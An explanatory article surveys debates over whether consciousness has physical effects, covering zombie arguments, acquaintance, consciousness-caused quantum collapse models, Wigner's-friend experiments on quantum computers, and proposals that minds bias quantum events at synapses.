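He adds that an ingredient with no influence on whether we cry or propose marriage isn't what people mean by consciousness. On such a view, he writes, each of us would be a zombie carrying a sealed box labelled "mental stuff". We could never look inside, because anything we learned would affect our behaviour.

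### Earlier versions

Carroll planned to call his paper on consciousness "The Zombie Argument for Physicalism", but changed its focus when he found that others had already published versions of the argument. He credits these versions to Balog, to Keith Frankish, to Richard Brown, and to Douglas Campbell, Jack Copeland and Zhuo-Ran Deng writing together.

Balog imagines a zombie philosopher in a purely physical world who repeats the argument against physicalism word for word. His conclusion is false, because physicalism is true in his world. Balog argues that his premises would be true if the original ones were, so the argument must be faulty. Her objection requires the zombie's word "pain" to refer to something, and she thinks it would refer to a state of his brain. Chalmers replies that when a zombie says it is conscious, the statement is either false or empty.

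Frankish (2007), in *The anti-zombie argument*, imagines creatures that have all our physical properties, no non-physical properties, and the same experiences as us. If these "anti-zombies" are conceivable, and whatever is conceivable is possible, then consciousness is physical. Brown (2010) makes a similar argument. Campbell, Copeland and Deng (2017), in *The Inconceivable Popularity of Conceivability Arguments*, generalise the point. For any argument of this form, including one for the existence of God, they construct a "mirror argument" with the opposite conclusion.

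These papers mostly attack the step from what we can conceive to what is possible. Frankish calls the result a stand-off, but some philosophers disagree. Sepetyi (2019), for example, defends Chalmers's view that only zombies are conceivable in *Why Phenomenal Zombies Are Conceivable Whereas Anti-Zombies Are not*. Carroll's argument about reports does not depend on how this dispute ends. It is closer to the philosopher Sydney Shoemaker's 1975 argument that if zombies could share our beliefs about experience and be wrong, our own beliefs would be unjustified.

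### Tables and software

Goff rejects the claim that consciousness does nothing to explain what people say in Ψ-world. If charge is a form of experience, experience moves every electron in the speaker's brain. Carroll had argued that a chain from a physical state to a mental state to behaviour is equivalent to one without the mental state. Goff answers that his view has no such chain, because the physical state and the mental state are the same thing.

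Carroll responds by comparing two identical coffee cups, one on a wooden table and the other on an iron table of the same shape. The iron plays a role in holding up its cup, but nobody would think that iron explains better than wood why cups don't fall. Both cups stay up because they are on tables. He makes the same point about software, an analogy that Goff had suggested. A program gives the same result on different computers, so the nature of the hardware doesn't explain the result.

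In *A Surprise Point of Agreement With Sean Carroll* (2021), Goff objects that this doesn't mean the hardware does nothing. He is satisfied if his consciousness underlies his behaviour as a laptop's hardware underlies a word processor. When a reader asked how behaviour would differ without consciousness, Goff replied that its absence ought to make a difference in the actual universe, but that Carroll is comparing different possible universes.

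Goff is right about causes. If someone removes the iron table and puts nothing in its place, the cup falls. Likewise, on Goff's view, removing experience from an electron would remove its charge. So P-world is a world with some other material in place of experience, not just our world with experience removed. Frankish notices this gap in the original zombie argument. If physical terms such as "charge" pick things out only by what they do, a zombie world might have the same structure as ours but be made of something else.

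The analogies support Carroll on evidence, however. We can't tell whether a table is wood or iron from the fact that it holds up a cup. Similarly, suppose a program prints "I am running on a laptop" on every computer. When it runs on a laptop, the message is true and the laptop produces it, but the message is not evidence that the machine is a laptop. If people would say they were conscious whatever their particles were made of, their saying so is not evidence for Goff's view either.

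Goff thinks we can learn about experience through our immediate awareness of our own, much as we can find out what a table is made of by tapping it. To reply to Carroll, he therefore needs to explain how this awareness differs from a report of the experience.

### Acquaintance

Chalmers offers such an account in his reply to Shoemaker. He assumes for the sake of argument that epiphenomenalism is true, which makes the account as hard as possible to give.

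Chalmers uses the example of Mary, a scientist who knows every physical fact about colour vision but has only ever seen black and white. When she first sees something red, she attends to the experience and forms the belief that it has *this* quality. Chalmers argues that the experience is part of the belief, because the quality she attends to supplies the belief's content. Zombie Mary's brain goes through the same changes and she says the same words, but she has no experience to supply that content. The corresponding part of her belief is empty, so she does not believe the same thing as Mary.

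On this account, Mary's acquaintance with the experience, a direct relation she has to it simply by having it, justifies her belief. The experience doesn't need to cause the belief because it is already part of it. If Chalmers is right, Carroll cannot conclude that our introspection is unreliable just because a zombie's is.

Bayne (2001), in *Chalmers on the Justification of Phenomenal Judgments*, disputes Chalmers's earlier claim that acquaintance makes some beliefs about experience certain. Chalmers answers that someone can be certain of being in pain without being certain what makes this certainty possible. The reply to Carroll does not need certainty anyway. Gertler, in *Renewed Acquaintance*, still holds that experience is part of some introspective judgments, but she makes more modest claims about what this allows us to know.

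Chalmers shows that an epiphenomenalist can consistently claim to know about experience. But if epiphenomenalism is true, Mary's knowledge has no influence on what she says about red, and Chalmers's own knowledge had none on the sentences in his paper. A zombie Chalmers would have written the same defence of acquaintance. Balog says that epiphenomenalism makes our knowledge of our own experience completely mysterious. Acquaintance offers an answer to that, but the match between what people know and what they say is still a coincidence. Russellian monists, by contrast, can count experience among the causes of speech, but they still have to explain how the experiences of particles make up Mary's experience of red, and why her words should describe it accurately.

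Carroll expects philosophers to invent special categories of introspection to escape his argument, and he is unlikely to accept this one. A physicalist can also agree that Mary knows her experience directly, but say that the experience is a state of her brain. Balog holds that a person could refer to a brain state directly, without thinking of it as a brain state.

### How much of the argument is physics

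The argument takes one premise from physics, that every report of experience has sufficient physical causes, and needs no other detail of the Core Theory. Leibniz could have made it in the seventeenth century, with colliding particles in place of quantum fields, because he already thought that the earlier motions of bodies determine how a speaker's lips move. The cutoff, locality and the limits on a fifth force matter only to views on which experience changes what particles do.

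Whether introspection can favour Ψ-world depends on what introspection is. If knowing that one is in pain only requires being in a state that leads one to say so, a zombie can have that knowledge too, and Carroll is right that introspection cannot favour Ψ-world. But if the pain itself is part of the knowledge, each person has evidence that no one else can check. Carroll's argument doesn't settle which account is true, and perfectly predicting the behaviour of every ion in the brain wouldn't settle it either.

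Carroll can still appeal to simplicity, since P-world has fewer basic ingredients. That is a good reason to prefer it if physical ingredients are enough for experience, but his opponents deny that they are. Clark, who also rejects panpsychism, grants that the Core Theory may predict everything his brain does. He objects that Carroll describes how people come to talk about redness but doesn't explain how the felt quality arises from nerve cells. Carroll says he has no good ideas about how consciousness works.

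## The proposal that consciousness collapses quantum states

Epiphenomenalists accept every prediction of physics but deny that experience has physical effects. A few physicists and philosophers think quantum mechanics makes this denial unnecessary, because physicists have never agreed on what makes a quantum state collapse. They suggest that consciousness causes the collapse. Experience would then have physical effects, even if every measurement still followed the Born rule.

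### The measurement problem

An electron's spin is always either up or down when someone measures it. Before that, it can be in a superposition, a quantum state that combines both possibilities, each with its own amplitude. Suppose the pointer on a measuring device moves to "up" for an electron with spin up and to "down" for one with spin down. The Schrödinger equation is linear, which means that each part of a superposition evolves as it would have done alone. A superposed electron therefore produces a superposed device:

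(a × up + b × down), pointer at rest → a × (up, pointer at "up") + b × (down, pointer at "down")

In *A Consciousness-Based Quantum Objective Collapse Model*, Okon and Sebastián (2018) add an observer who looks at the pointer. If she also obeys the Schrödinger equation, she ends up in a superposition of seeing "up" and seeing "down". But people who do such experiments report one result or the other.

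Textbook authors avoid this conclusion by adding that the state collapses when a measurement takes place, but they don't define a measurement. The measurement problem is that the device consists of the same kinds of particles as everything else, so it is unclear why it should follow a different rule, or at what point that rule takes over.

Decoherence is only part of an answer. It makes interference between the pointer's two positions practically impossible to observe, because air molecules and light bounce off the pointer and carry away information about its position. But the combined state of the pointer and its surroundings still contains both positions, and decoherence does not select one.

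Several solutions to the measurement problem give consciousness no special role. In the many-worlds interpretation, which Hugh Everett proposed in 1957, the wave function never collapses. Both results occur, and a different version of the observer sees each. Defenders of this interpretation have to explain why the Born rule works if every possible result occurs. In pilot-wave theory, which David Bohm published in 1952, particles always have definite positions. The wave function guides the particles, and their positions determine what the pointer shows.

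Physical collapse theories change the Schrödinger equation instead. In the 1986 theory of Ghirardi, Rimini and Weber, each particle suddenly becomes localised at random, on average about once in 300 million years. A pointer contains so many particles that one of them does this almost immediately, and because their positions are linked, the whole pointer ends up in one place.

Chalmers and McQueen (2021), in *Consciousness and the Collapse of the Wave Function*, point out that having rivals does not refute an interpretation, since every interpretation has them. That is fair, but it also means that the measurement problem only leaves room for the idea that minds have physical effects, and is not in itself evidence for it.

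### From von Neumann to Stapp

In 1932 the mathematician John von Neumann argued that physicists must divide the world into an observed system and an observer, but can draw the line almost anywhere, such as between the electron and the device, at the observer's retina, or inside the brain. Mohammadian, in *If Consciousness Causes Collapse, the Zombie Argument Fails*, recounts how others moved the line past everything material, leaving only a non-physical consciousness as the observer. Von Neumann did not clearly go that far. Fritz London and Edmond Bauer wrote in 1939 that the observer's consciousness plays an essential role, but *The Quantum Measurement Problem* (2025) interprets this to mean only that the observer learns something.

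The physicist Eugene Wigner made the best-known case in 1961. He imagined a friend who measures a particle in a sealed laboratory while Wigner waits outside. If the Schrödinger equation applies to everything in the laboratory, the friend is in a superposition of having seen each result until Wigner asks what the friend saw. Wigner thought this absurd, because it would leave his friend "in a state of suspended animation". He concluded that the equation must fail for conscious beings.

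Wigner abandoned the idea after learning of Heinz-Dieter Zeh's work on decoherence. Decoherence explains, without appeal to minds, why nobody observes interference between two states of a friend. It doesn't refute Wigner's proposal, though, because it doesn't select an outcome.

Henry Stapp, another physicist, has developed the idea since the 1990s. In his version, consciousness collapses whatever quantity a person is observing, such as the position of a pointer. Something must determine which quantity that is, so Stapp adds a process in which the mind asks "a question of nature". Chalmers and McQueen object that Stapp treats this process as basic, and that any account of how the mind's question picks out a physical quantity will be complicated.

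The philosopher David Albert made the more general objection that if collapse depends on consciousness, nobody can predict how matter will behave without knowing exactly which things are conscious. Wigner did not specify which things are. Chalmers and McQueen answer that a mathematical theory of consciousness could do so.

They also point out that the usual objections are circular. Many physicists reject consciousness-caused collapse because it seems to require a non-physical mind. Many philosophers reject non-physical minds that affect matter because they hold that physics is complete. But if consciousness causes collapse, physics is not complete in the relevant sense, so the two objections cannot support each other. This reply works only against someone who relies on both. A physicist who prefers many worlds or pilot waves has an independent reason to deny that minds cause collapse.

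### Why consciousness could never begin

The simplest form of Wigner's idea is that consciousness can never be in a superposition. A brain about to enter a superposition of two experiences collapses at once to one of them. Chalmers and McQueen show that this version fails because of the quantum Zeno effect. *The Quantum Zeno Effect* (Venugopalan 2012) traces the effect to work by Leonid Khalfin in the 1960s and a 1977 paper by Baidyanath Misra and George Sudarshan.

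A quantum system cannot jump smoothly from one definite state to another. It has to pass through superpositions of the two. *Dynamical Consequences of Strong Entanglement* gives the probability of finding a system still in its initial state after a short time *t*:

P(t) = 1 − (ΔE)²t²

Here ΔE is the spread of the system's possible energies, in suitable units. The chance that it has left grows with the square of the time, so a check after half the time finds a quarter of the chance. If someone divides *t* into *N* equal intervals and measures the system after each one, the probability that it is still in its initial state every time is

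[1 − (ΔE)²(t/N)²]ᴺ ≈ 1 − (ΔE)²t²/N

As *N* grows, this approaches one. If a system left alone would certainly switch from one state to another in a second, then with ten evenly spaced measurements it has a 78 per cent chance of being in its initial state every time. The chance rises to 97.6 per cent with 100 measurements and 99.8 per cent with 1,000. Under continuous measurement, the system never changes.

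A ban on superposed consciousness has the same mathematical effect as continuously measuring whether a brain is conscious and what it is experiencing. Someone in a dreamless sleep could therefore never wake up. The early universe presumably contained no consciousness, so none could ever have appeared. Chalmers and McQueen consider this objection conclusive.

### A collapse that takes time

To avoid the Zeno problem, Chalmers and McQueen let consciousness enter superpositions but make those superpositions unstable. They adapt continuous spontaneous localization, a physical collapse theory that Philip Pearle developed, in which matter in a superposition of different places gradually collapses to one of them.

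Pearle explained the process with a gambling game. One player starts with $60 and the other with $40. They toss a fair coin repeatedly, and the loser of each toss pays the winner a dollar until one player has all the money. The player who started with $60 has exactly a 60 per cent chance of winning it all. In Pearle's theory, the squared sizes of the amplitudes fluctuate at random, like the players' money, until one reaches 1 and the others reach 0. Each outcome therefore has the probability given by the Born rule.

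Pearle's equation needs a quantity whose superpositions shrink. Chalmers and McQueen take this quantity from integrated information theory (IIT), which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi proposed in 2004. The theory's measure of consciousness, Φ, is how much of a system's cause-and-effect structure disappears when one cuts the connections between its parts. The simplest example is a dyad, a pair of on–off units that swap states at every step. Each unit's next state depends on the other, so cutting a connection makes a difference, and Φ is above zero. IIT therefore counts the dyad as slightly conscious, which many critics see as a reason to reject the theory. Chalmers and McQueen do not endorse IIT, but they need a measure as precise as Φ to put in the equation.

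Φ measures only how much consciousness there is. A person in a dark, isolated room might face a screen that is in a superposition of blue and green. If seeing blue and seeing green have the same Φ, a law that acts on differences in Φ will leave the person in a superposition of both experiences. Chalmers and McQueen therefore use what they call a Q-shape, which in IIT describes the kind of experience as well as the amount.

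A Q-shape is a list of probabilities. For a dyad in which A is on and B is off, we find part of the list by holding A on and letting B be random. After the swap, B is certainly on, and A is equally likely to be on or off. If A had been off instead, B would certainly be off after the swap. The probabilities differ, so these two states of the dyad have different Q-shapes, even though they have the same Φ.

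For a single feature of the Q-shape, which we can call Q, the law has this form:

dψ = [−iH dt + √λ (Q − ⟨Q⟩) dW − ½λ (Q − ⟨Q⟩)² dt] ψ

The term with *H* is the ordinary Schrödinger evolution. The other two terms produce the gambling game. In them, *dW* is random noise, ⟨Q⟩ is the average value of Q in the current state, and λ sets the speed of collapse. Interference between two alternatives with values q₁ and q₂ fades at a rate of ½λ(q₁ − q₂)², so a superposition of two very different experiences collapses faster than a superposition of two similar ones.

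Consciousness can now begin. The universe starts out unconscious, and at some point a small part of its quantum state comes to contain a conscious system. The state will usually collapse back to the unconscious alternative, but after enough repetitions it will collapse to the conscious one.

### What the escape costs

The speed λ must be low enough for people to wake up and high enough that they never notice a superposition. Okon and Sebastián say the values that work in ordinary collapse theories would also work for consciousness. But they do not calculate this for a brain, and those values suit a law about the positions of particles. Chalmers and McQueen list as an open question whether any value avoids the Zeno effect.

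A deeper problem is that people would often be in superpositions of slightly different experiences. Chalmers and McQueen think the best account may be that a superposed experience is a further kind of experience, which nobody can notice or describe, and they call this "a significant cost of the view". It would be unlike double vision, which is a single definite experience that a person can report. Allowing superposed experiences also weakens the original motivation for the proposal. Wigner thought consciousness must cause collapse because a superposed mind was absurd. If superposed minds are possible, a defender of many worlds can ask why they need to collapse.

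The theory also faces the same difficulties as other collapse theories, such as making collapse consistent with relativity. Chalmers and McQueen have considerable sympathy for the many-worlds interpretation, and they present their theory as worth exploring rather than as true.

### One measure of consciousness or many

Okon and Sebastián had already built a simpler version with Φ itself in the collapse equation. They treat Φ as a physical property, so their theory needs no non-physical mind. They answer the worry about equal values of Φ by arguing that different measurement results affect the surroundings differently, which affects the observer's brain and so its Φ. Chalmers and McQueen reply that someone in a dark, isolated room sees only the screen.

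Kent (2020), in *Collapse and Measures of Consciousness*, gives Okon and Sebastián a better defence. Blue and green light are very unlikely to make exactly the same number of cells fire along exactly matching paths, and blue brings back different memories from green. Even if the two values of Φ coincided, they would soon differ. A small difference might be enough for collapse, because in some theories of gravity-induced collapse a tiny difference between gravitational fields has a rapid effect.

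An artificial network might be designed to respond to the two colours in perfectly matching ways. Kent points out that IIT assigns the same experience to networks with the same structure, so a superposition of exact mirror images would not be a superposition of different experiences. Differently structured states could still have equal Φ. But nobody knows what such a network would experience in a superposition, if perhaps anything, and intuitions about human colour vision cannot settle the question.

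Kent's argument shows that a single measure of consciousness, such as Φ in integrated information theory (IIT), could be enough to explain why people have definite experiences. But if only Φ matters, experience has a limited causal role. The amount of consciousness causes collapse, while the difference between experiencing blue and experiencing green has no effect of its own. Kent also doubts the wider programme, because collapse theories are somewhat ad hoc and critics find many of IIT's implications implausible.

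Another difficulty for Okon and Sebastián is that their law removes superpositions of different perceptions but allows a single, definite perception of a pointer in two places at once. They suggest that we evolved not to have such perceptions, because a brain that tracked the world in several incompatible ways would gather unreliable information. This explains why a brain would settle on one way of tracking things, but not why that way should involve definite positions. They accept that creatures with other brains could perceive superpositions.

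McQueen, Durham and Müller (2026), in *Quantum Superpositions of Conscious States in a Minimal Integrated Information Model*, found a problem with the version that uses Q-shapes. They calculated how much the dyad's four states differ:

| | Both off | Only B on | Only A on | Both on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both off | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Only B on | 2 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Only A on | 2 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Both on | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

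A law with one collapse quantity gives each state one number and makes the collapse rate depend on the gaps between those numbers, which amounts to placing the four states on a line. But the distances in the table follow the pattern of a square, with neighbouring corners closer together than opposite ones, and no arrangement on a line preserves that pattern. One arrangement that McQueen and colleagues tried gave the states the numbers 2, 0, 4 and 6, in the order of the table. A superposition of "only B on" and "both on" would then collapse nine times as fast as one of "both off" and "only B on", although the experiences in each pair differ by the same amount.

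More collapse quantities solve the problem. Three would be enough for these four states, but a general law that covers every component of a Q-shape needs many more:

(2ⁿ − 1) × (2dⁿ + 1)

This is the number for a system of *n* units with *d* states each. It comes to 27 for a dyad and 385 for three units with three states each. If the dyad's units are quantum systems, as Chalmers and McQueen's theory requires, the number is 99.

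The latest version of IIT does not help. It assigns the same experience to all four states of the dyad, but it describes experiences by relations among their parts. One five-unit network has more than 13,000 relations, and a brain has tens of billions of nerve cells. The result removes much of the appeal of a simple law linking mind and matter, though it doesn't make the theory inconsistent.

### Tests with quantum computers

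Unlike most claims about consciousness, these theories make predictions that differ from those of unitary evolution. *Experimental Approaches to Distinguishing Quantum Collapse from Unitary Evolution* (2025) proposes a test simple enough to follow in full. A qubit, the quantum counterpart of a bit, starts in an equal superposition of 0 and 1. An automatic device reads it and sets a second qubit to the same value. If nothing has collapsed, the pair is in the state

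(00 + 11)/√2

The experimenter now applies an operation that turns 00 into (00 + 11)/√2 and 11 into (00 − 11)/√2. The two contributions to 11 cancel, so measuring the second qubit always gives 0. But if the device caused a collapse, the pair was already either 00 or 11, so nothing cancels and measuring the second qubit gives 1 half the time.

The same method would test Wigner's idea if a conscious observer replaced the device. This would be difficult because the experimenter would have to control everything that carries a trace of the result, including the observer's memory. By 2019 physicists had observed interference in molecules of about 2,000 atoms, which already counts against any panpsychist theory in which the experiences of particles or small molecules cause rapid collapse.

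Chalmers and McQueen suggest testing a dyad next. A 2016 experiment put two qubits in a superposition of swapping and not swapping, but without the feedback that IIT requires for consciousness. McQueen and colleagues describe a circuit with feedback, which could possibly be built by sending two photons through crossed optical cables that loop back to the start. Whether this system counts as conscious depends on what one takes its units to be. If they are the photons, neither affects the other and Φ for the pair is zero, but if they are the two places in the cables, each determines the other's next state and Φ is positive.

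Chalmers and McQueen expect such experiments to show ordinary interference, which would refute the combination of standard IIT and rapid collapse. A defender could then say that consciousness needs a higher Φ, that collapse is slow, or that IIT is wrong. Each experiment would therefore rule out a particular theory, but not the general idea that consciousness collapses quantum states.

Other physicists are working towards a version of Wigner's friend with an artificial observer. In the simplest set-up, Charlie and Bob each receive one of two linked particles. Charlie measures his inside a sealed laboratory. Alice, outside the laboratory, either asks Charlie for his result or reverses everything that happened inside and measures his particle in a different way. Bob chooses between two measurements of his own.

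The experimenters check whether a certain combination of the results, *S*, exceeds zero. It cannot if two assumptions hold: whatever Charlie observed is a single fact for everyone, and a free choice is unrelated to relevant events that no signal from it could reach. Quantum mechanics allows *S* to reach 2√2 − 2, or about 0.83. If Charlie's consciousness causes a collapse, Alice cannot undo his measurement, and *S* should stay at or below zero.

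*A strong no-go theorem on the Wigner's friend paradox* (2019) reports a first experiment, with photons as the friends. *Towards violations of Local Friendliness with quantum computers* (Zeng, Labib and Russo, 2024) reports a test that used groups of qubits and again exceeded the limit. *Extended Wigner's Friend Scenarios with Agent-like Observers on Quantum Computers* (Laux and Cavalcanti, November 2026) reports the most elaborate test so far, run on an IBM quantum computer. In each version of this test, Charlie was a small program that stored its result and acted on it. One program switched a two-state device on or off, another predicted the result of a later measurement, and a third set the size of a bet on such a result. The results exceeded the limit with every program.

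These results agree with unitary evolution, but few people would call the programs conscious. The researchers had worked out the betting rules in advance, and the circuit only followed them. Laux and Cavalcanti call the programs toy agents and describe the work as a first step. Zeng and colleagues cite an estimate that a human-level artificial observer would need about 10¹⁹ error-corrected qubits.

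Even that test could be inconclusive. Kent (2023), in *Friendly thoughts on thoughtful friendliness*, argues that the observer may have to be conscious, rather than just have human-level ability. If so, an intelligent but unconscious program would exceed the limit without refuting Wigner. Chalmers and McQueen add that collapse might depend on biological features of the brain that a simulation lacks.

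*Observer Influence on Quantum Interference* describes a more direct attempt, in which 47 people chosen for their powers of attention alternately observed an interference device and looked away. The experimenters' preregistered predictions failed. They then reported a very strong effect from an exploratory analysis, but an effect found by searching the data afterwards needs a new experiment to confirm it. As of late 2026, no experiment had put a system that most people would agree is conscious into a controlled superposition.

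### Does collapse give a mind any control?

In Goff's example, the Born rule gives a 90 per cent chance that he will water his plant. If consciousness causes collapse and the outcome follows the Born rule, the chance is still 90 per cent, as it would be if some unconscious feature of the brain caused the collapse. Goff's consciousness would make one outcome definite, but it would not make him any more likely to water the plant.

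Chalmers and McQueen call this a "dice-rolling role" and accept most of the objection. They answer that consciousness would still cause the collapse, and might explain why people act in one definite way. That gives experience a physical effect, but a much smaller one than most people expect. They expect thirst, for example, to make someone more likely to get a drink. The obvious way to strengthen the role is to let minds change the probabilities of the outcomes, which means giving up the Born rule.

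In Stapp's theory, a mind might control its brain without biasing any single outcome. The Zeno calculation uses the Born rule throughout, but the system's chance of changing depends on how often someone measures it. A mind that could choose what to measure and how often might therefore hold its brain in one state, such as an intention to act. The brain's later behaviour would then depend on choices that Stapp's physics does not determine. In Chalmers and McQueen's theory, a fixed law sets the timing, so the mind has nothing to choose.

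Their law would also be very hard to detect in the forecast test. Suppose a brain is in a superposition of two experiences, with squared amplitudes of 0.36 and 0.64, and that a certain sodium ion is inside a nerve cell with probability 0.50 in the first case and 0.25 in the second. If the state collapses, the overall probability is

0.36 × 0.50 + 0.64 × 0.25 = 0.34

Without collapse, the calculation must include a term for interference between the two alternatives. Decoherence in a warm brain makes that term far too small to measure, so the prediction is again 0.34. The Core Theory could therefore predict the ion's behavior correctly to any achievable accuracy even if consciousness caused collapse.

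Completeness is harder to judge. In Okon and Sebastián's physicalist version, physical causes fix all the chances, so physics is complete. The collapse law still depends on how the whole brain is organised, and nobody could derive it from the laws that govern a few particles. In one version of Chalmers and McQueen's theory, consciousness is non-physical. The physical state of the brain still fixes the chances, but only through the experience that triggers the collapse. Papineau's requirement of an immediate physical cause excludes this version, though no measurement of the ion could distinguish it from the physicalist one.

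## Proposals that place the mind's influence in quantum events inside neurons

If consciousness collapses quantum states but the results still follow the Born rule, deciding to raise an arm doesn't make the arm more likely to rise. John Eccles, who shared a Nobel Prize in 1963 for work on how nerve cells signal to one another, wanted the mind to do more than this. He believed that a non-physical self acts on the brain, and in 1992 he and the physicist Friedrich Beck proposed that it does so by changing the odds of a chance event at the junctions between nerve cells.

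The physicist Roger Penrose and the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff propose that gravity collapses quantum states inside nerve cells and that each collapse is a moment of experience. Their theory, unlike Eccles's, does not need a mind that interferes with physics from outside.

### Chance at the synapse

Most nerve cells communicate chemically. When an electrical impulse reaches a synapse, the junction with the next cell, a small packet of transmitter chemical may fuse with the cell membrane and empty into the gap. This release, called exocytosis, often doesn't happen. *The causal consciousness* cites measurements in which an impulse caused release with a probability of 0.16 to 0.30. Georgiev (2021) uses a probability of 0.35 for the cortex in *Quantum propensities in the brain cortex and free will*.

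Beck and Eccles suggested that the randomness of transmitter release is quantum. In their model, something must get past an energy barrier to trigger the release. Heat can sometimes push it over, but a quantum particle can also tunnel through, because its wave function extends to the far side. For tunnelling to outweigh heat at room temperature, the energies must exceed about 0.01 eV and whatever tunnels must have an effective mass below about ten electron masses, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Quantum Approaches to Consciousness* (2004). These conditions rule out a whole packet of transmitter, but an electron moving between two molecules would meet them.

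The model yields release probabilities between 0 and 0.7, which agrees with experiment. This is weak support, because almost any measured value would fall in that wide a range and thermal noise can also make release unpredictable. Varying the temperature would be a better test, because warming speeds up a heat-driven trigger but does not affect pure tunnelling. But other steps in release also depend on temperature, so experimenters would have to isolate the trigger.

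Even a confirmed quantum trigger would not in itself involve a mind. Eccles added the mind by proposing that an intention works "by momentarily increasing the probability of exocytosis", and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that he and Beck gave no further justification. The mind would also have to bias a great many synapses in a coordinated way, because mental activity goes with the coordinated firing of thousands of cells, and independent chance events at their synapses would mostly produce noise.

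### Picking outcomes and changing the odds

The idea is attractive because the transmitter might have been released anyway, so the mind seems to break no law. Summhammer (2024) defends a version of it in *Mental intervention in quantum scattering of ions without violating conservation laws*. He thinks Beck and Eccles worded their proposal badly, because raising the probability of tunnelling would mean changing the barrier or the particle's charge. In his view, the mind leaves the probabilities unchanged and picks one of the possible outcomes.

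In Summhammer's model, an ion that collides with a water molecule enters a superposition of many directions, and the mind selects the one it wants. He calculates that about 1,800 positive ions crossing the membrane along four micrometres of a nerve fibre would start an impulse. In a variant, no ions cross the membrane. Instead, 3,800 of the 30,400 unbalanced charges in two neighbouring sections of the cell must drift from one section to the other. Random motion typically changes the number in a section by about 87, so the required shift is some 43 times the usual fluctuation. Summhammer puts the probability of this shift at around 10⁻⁴⁰⁴.

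He accepts that this would violate the second law of thermodynamics, the statistical law that disorder tends to increase, but argues that each individual collision obeys the laws of physics. He compares it to an atom of uranium-238, which has an expected lifetime of billions of years but could decay within the hour.

The proposed influence is better compared to an atom that decays whenever someone wants it to than to a single early decay, which would be unremarkable. The Born rule gives probabilities for long sequences of events as well as for single ones. If a sequence with a probability of 10⁻⁴⁰⁴ occurs every time a person decides to move, the rule is wrong about brains. Summhammer himself says that the predicted and observed frequencies of firing would not match.

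In *Volition and Physical Laws*, Burns (1999) asks whether a mind could balance its choices so that the long-run averages come out right. Burns considers someone who has a 1 in 100 chance of reciting a nursery rhyme whenever they think of it. The chance that they recite it three times in a row is one in a million. If they did this today by free choice and the average still had to hold, they could think of it daily for about 3,000 years and never do it again. Burns concludes that a mind that orders chance events needs a new principle, which would be a radical addition to physics.

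A subtler proposal would keep each synapse's release probability at 0.30 but let the mind choose which synapses release together. Measurements of one synapse at a time would still match the Born rule's predictions, but the rule also covers combinations of outcomes. If it gives two independent synapses a 0.09 probability of releasing together, and a mind raises this to 0.20, the mind has violated the rule even though each synapse still releases 30% of the time on average.

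Any such change is a case of Carroll's altered Born rule, p = f(ψ, M), in which probabilities also depend on a mental feature, M. He calls this "a wild modification of conventional physics, not merely a loophole within it". A serious version would have to define M and *f* and specify how M changes over time. Some defenders agree that they are changing the theory. Henry Stapp insisted for years that his account left orthodox quantum mechanics unchanged, but in 2015 he proposed that the values in observers' minds bias quantum outcomes. Ulrich Mohrhoff, who takes interactionism seriously, argues in *Interactionism, energy conservation, and the violation of physical laws* that it implies departures from physical law despite quantum indeterminism.

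A biased rule could also conflict with relativity. Suppose two distant particles are entangled, so that whenever one is spin up the other is spin down, and each result is equally likely. If a mind could make one particle come out "up" 60 per cent of the time, the other would at once come out "down" 60 per cent of the time. With enough pairs, the mind could use this to send a message faster than light. A defender could limit the bias to unentangled particles, but ions in a warm brain are constantly becoming entangled with their surroundings.

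Experimenters have tested the ordinary Born rule directly. Because it squares amplitudes, alternatives can interfere only in pairs, so the probabilities of light reaching a detector through three slits must satisfy

P(ABC) − P(AB) − P(BC) − P(AC) + P(A) + P(B) + P(C) = 0

where P(AB), for example, is the probability with slits A and B open. In 2010 Urbasi Sinha and colleagues found that the sum was zero to within about one per cent of the ordinary interference between two slits. This limits changes to the rule that apply everywhere. It says little about a rule that changes only when M is present, since nobody supposes that the slits were thinking.

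Georgiev avoids these problems by leaving the quantum probability rule unchanged. He treats a choice as an ordinary quantum outcome and measures free will by how unpredictable the outcome is, in bits. A synapse that releases with probability 0.35 has 0.934 bits of free will per impulse, and the whole cortex has more than 96 terabytes per second. Physicists have no reason to object to the probabilities, but by this measure a fair quantum coin is freer than a person who reliably keeps promises. The proposal also gives the mind no influence over the probabilities, which Eccles wanted it to have.

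### How far uncertainty stretches

Another version of the proposal has the mind move things by amounts too small for quantum mechanics to forbid. It relies on Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, which people often read as permission to borrow a small amount of energy for a short time:

ΔE × Δt ≈ ħ/2

Here ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π, about 1.05 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. Reading the formula as a loan is questionable, but one can still ask whether the loan would be large enough.

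The biologist David Wilson asked this in 1999. Burns's *The Action of Consciousness and the Uncertainty Principle* reports that Wilson found the mind could neither shift the gate of a sodium channel for long enough to let ions through nor move a packet of transmitter, the mechanism Eccles had favoured in 1970. Wilson tried several other ways of starting a nerve impulse, but none fitted within the limit because objects of cellular size are too heavy.

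Peter Clarke, a neuroscientist, examined the Beck–Eccles model in *Neuroscience, quantum indeterminism and the Cartesian soul* (2014). Discover's *Could quantum mechanics save the soul?* quotes his estimate that an influence lasting 10 milliseconds could hide only 5.2 × 10⁻³⁰ joules. That figure actually fits 10 microseconds. For 10 milliseconds, the formula gives

1.05 × 10⁻³⁴ ÷ (2 × 0.01) ≈ 5.3 × 10⁻³³ joules

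The correction makes Clarke's case stronger. Thermal energy at body temperature is about 4.3 × 10⁻²¹ joules per molecule, which is nearly 10¹² times the hidden energy, rather than Clarke's 10⁹. Clarke also argues that chaos in the brain, which has been suggested as a way to amplify a tiny nudge, would amplify thermal noise as well, and that nerve cells already have to work reliably despite that noise.

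These estimates count against a mind that pushes molecules within the limits of uncertainty. They are much less relevant to a mind that selects among alternatives already present in a superposition, because an electron can tunnel through a barrier without the energy to climb it. Clarke recognises that other kinds of quantum indeterminism can be much larger, but says nobody has shown that they play a role in the brain. Burns accepts Wilson's results and proposes instead that the mind lines up the random motions of about 2,000 water molecules. Each shift stays within the uncertainty limit, but so many coordinated shifts would again be extremely improbable under the ordinary rules.

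### An effect nobody would have noticed

A large bias in transmitter release would probably have attracted attention by now. A small one might not. Suppose physics gives a synapse a release probability of 0.30 and a mind raises it to 0.31. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, using the usual 5 per cent threshold for significance, an experimenter would need about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.30 × 0.70 ÷ (0.01)² ≈ 16,500 trials

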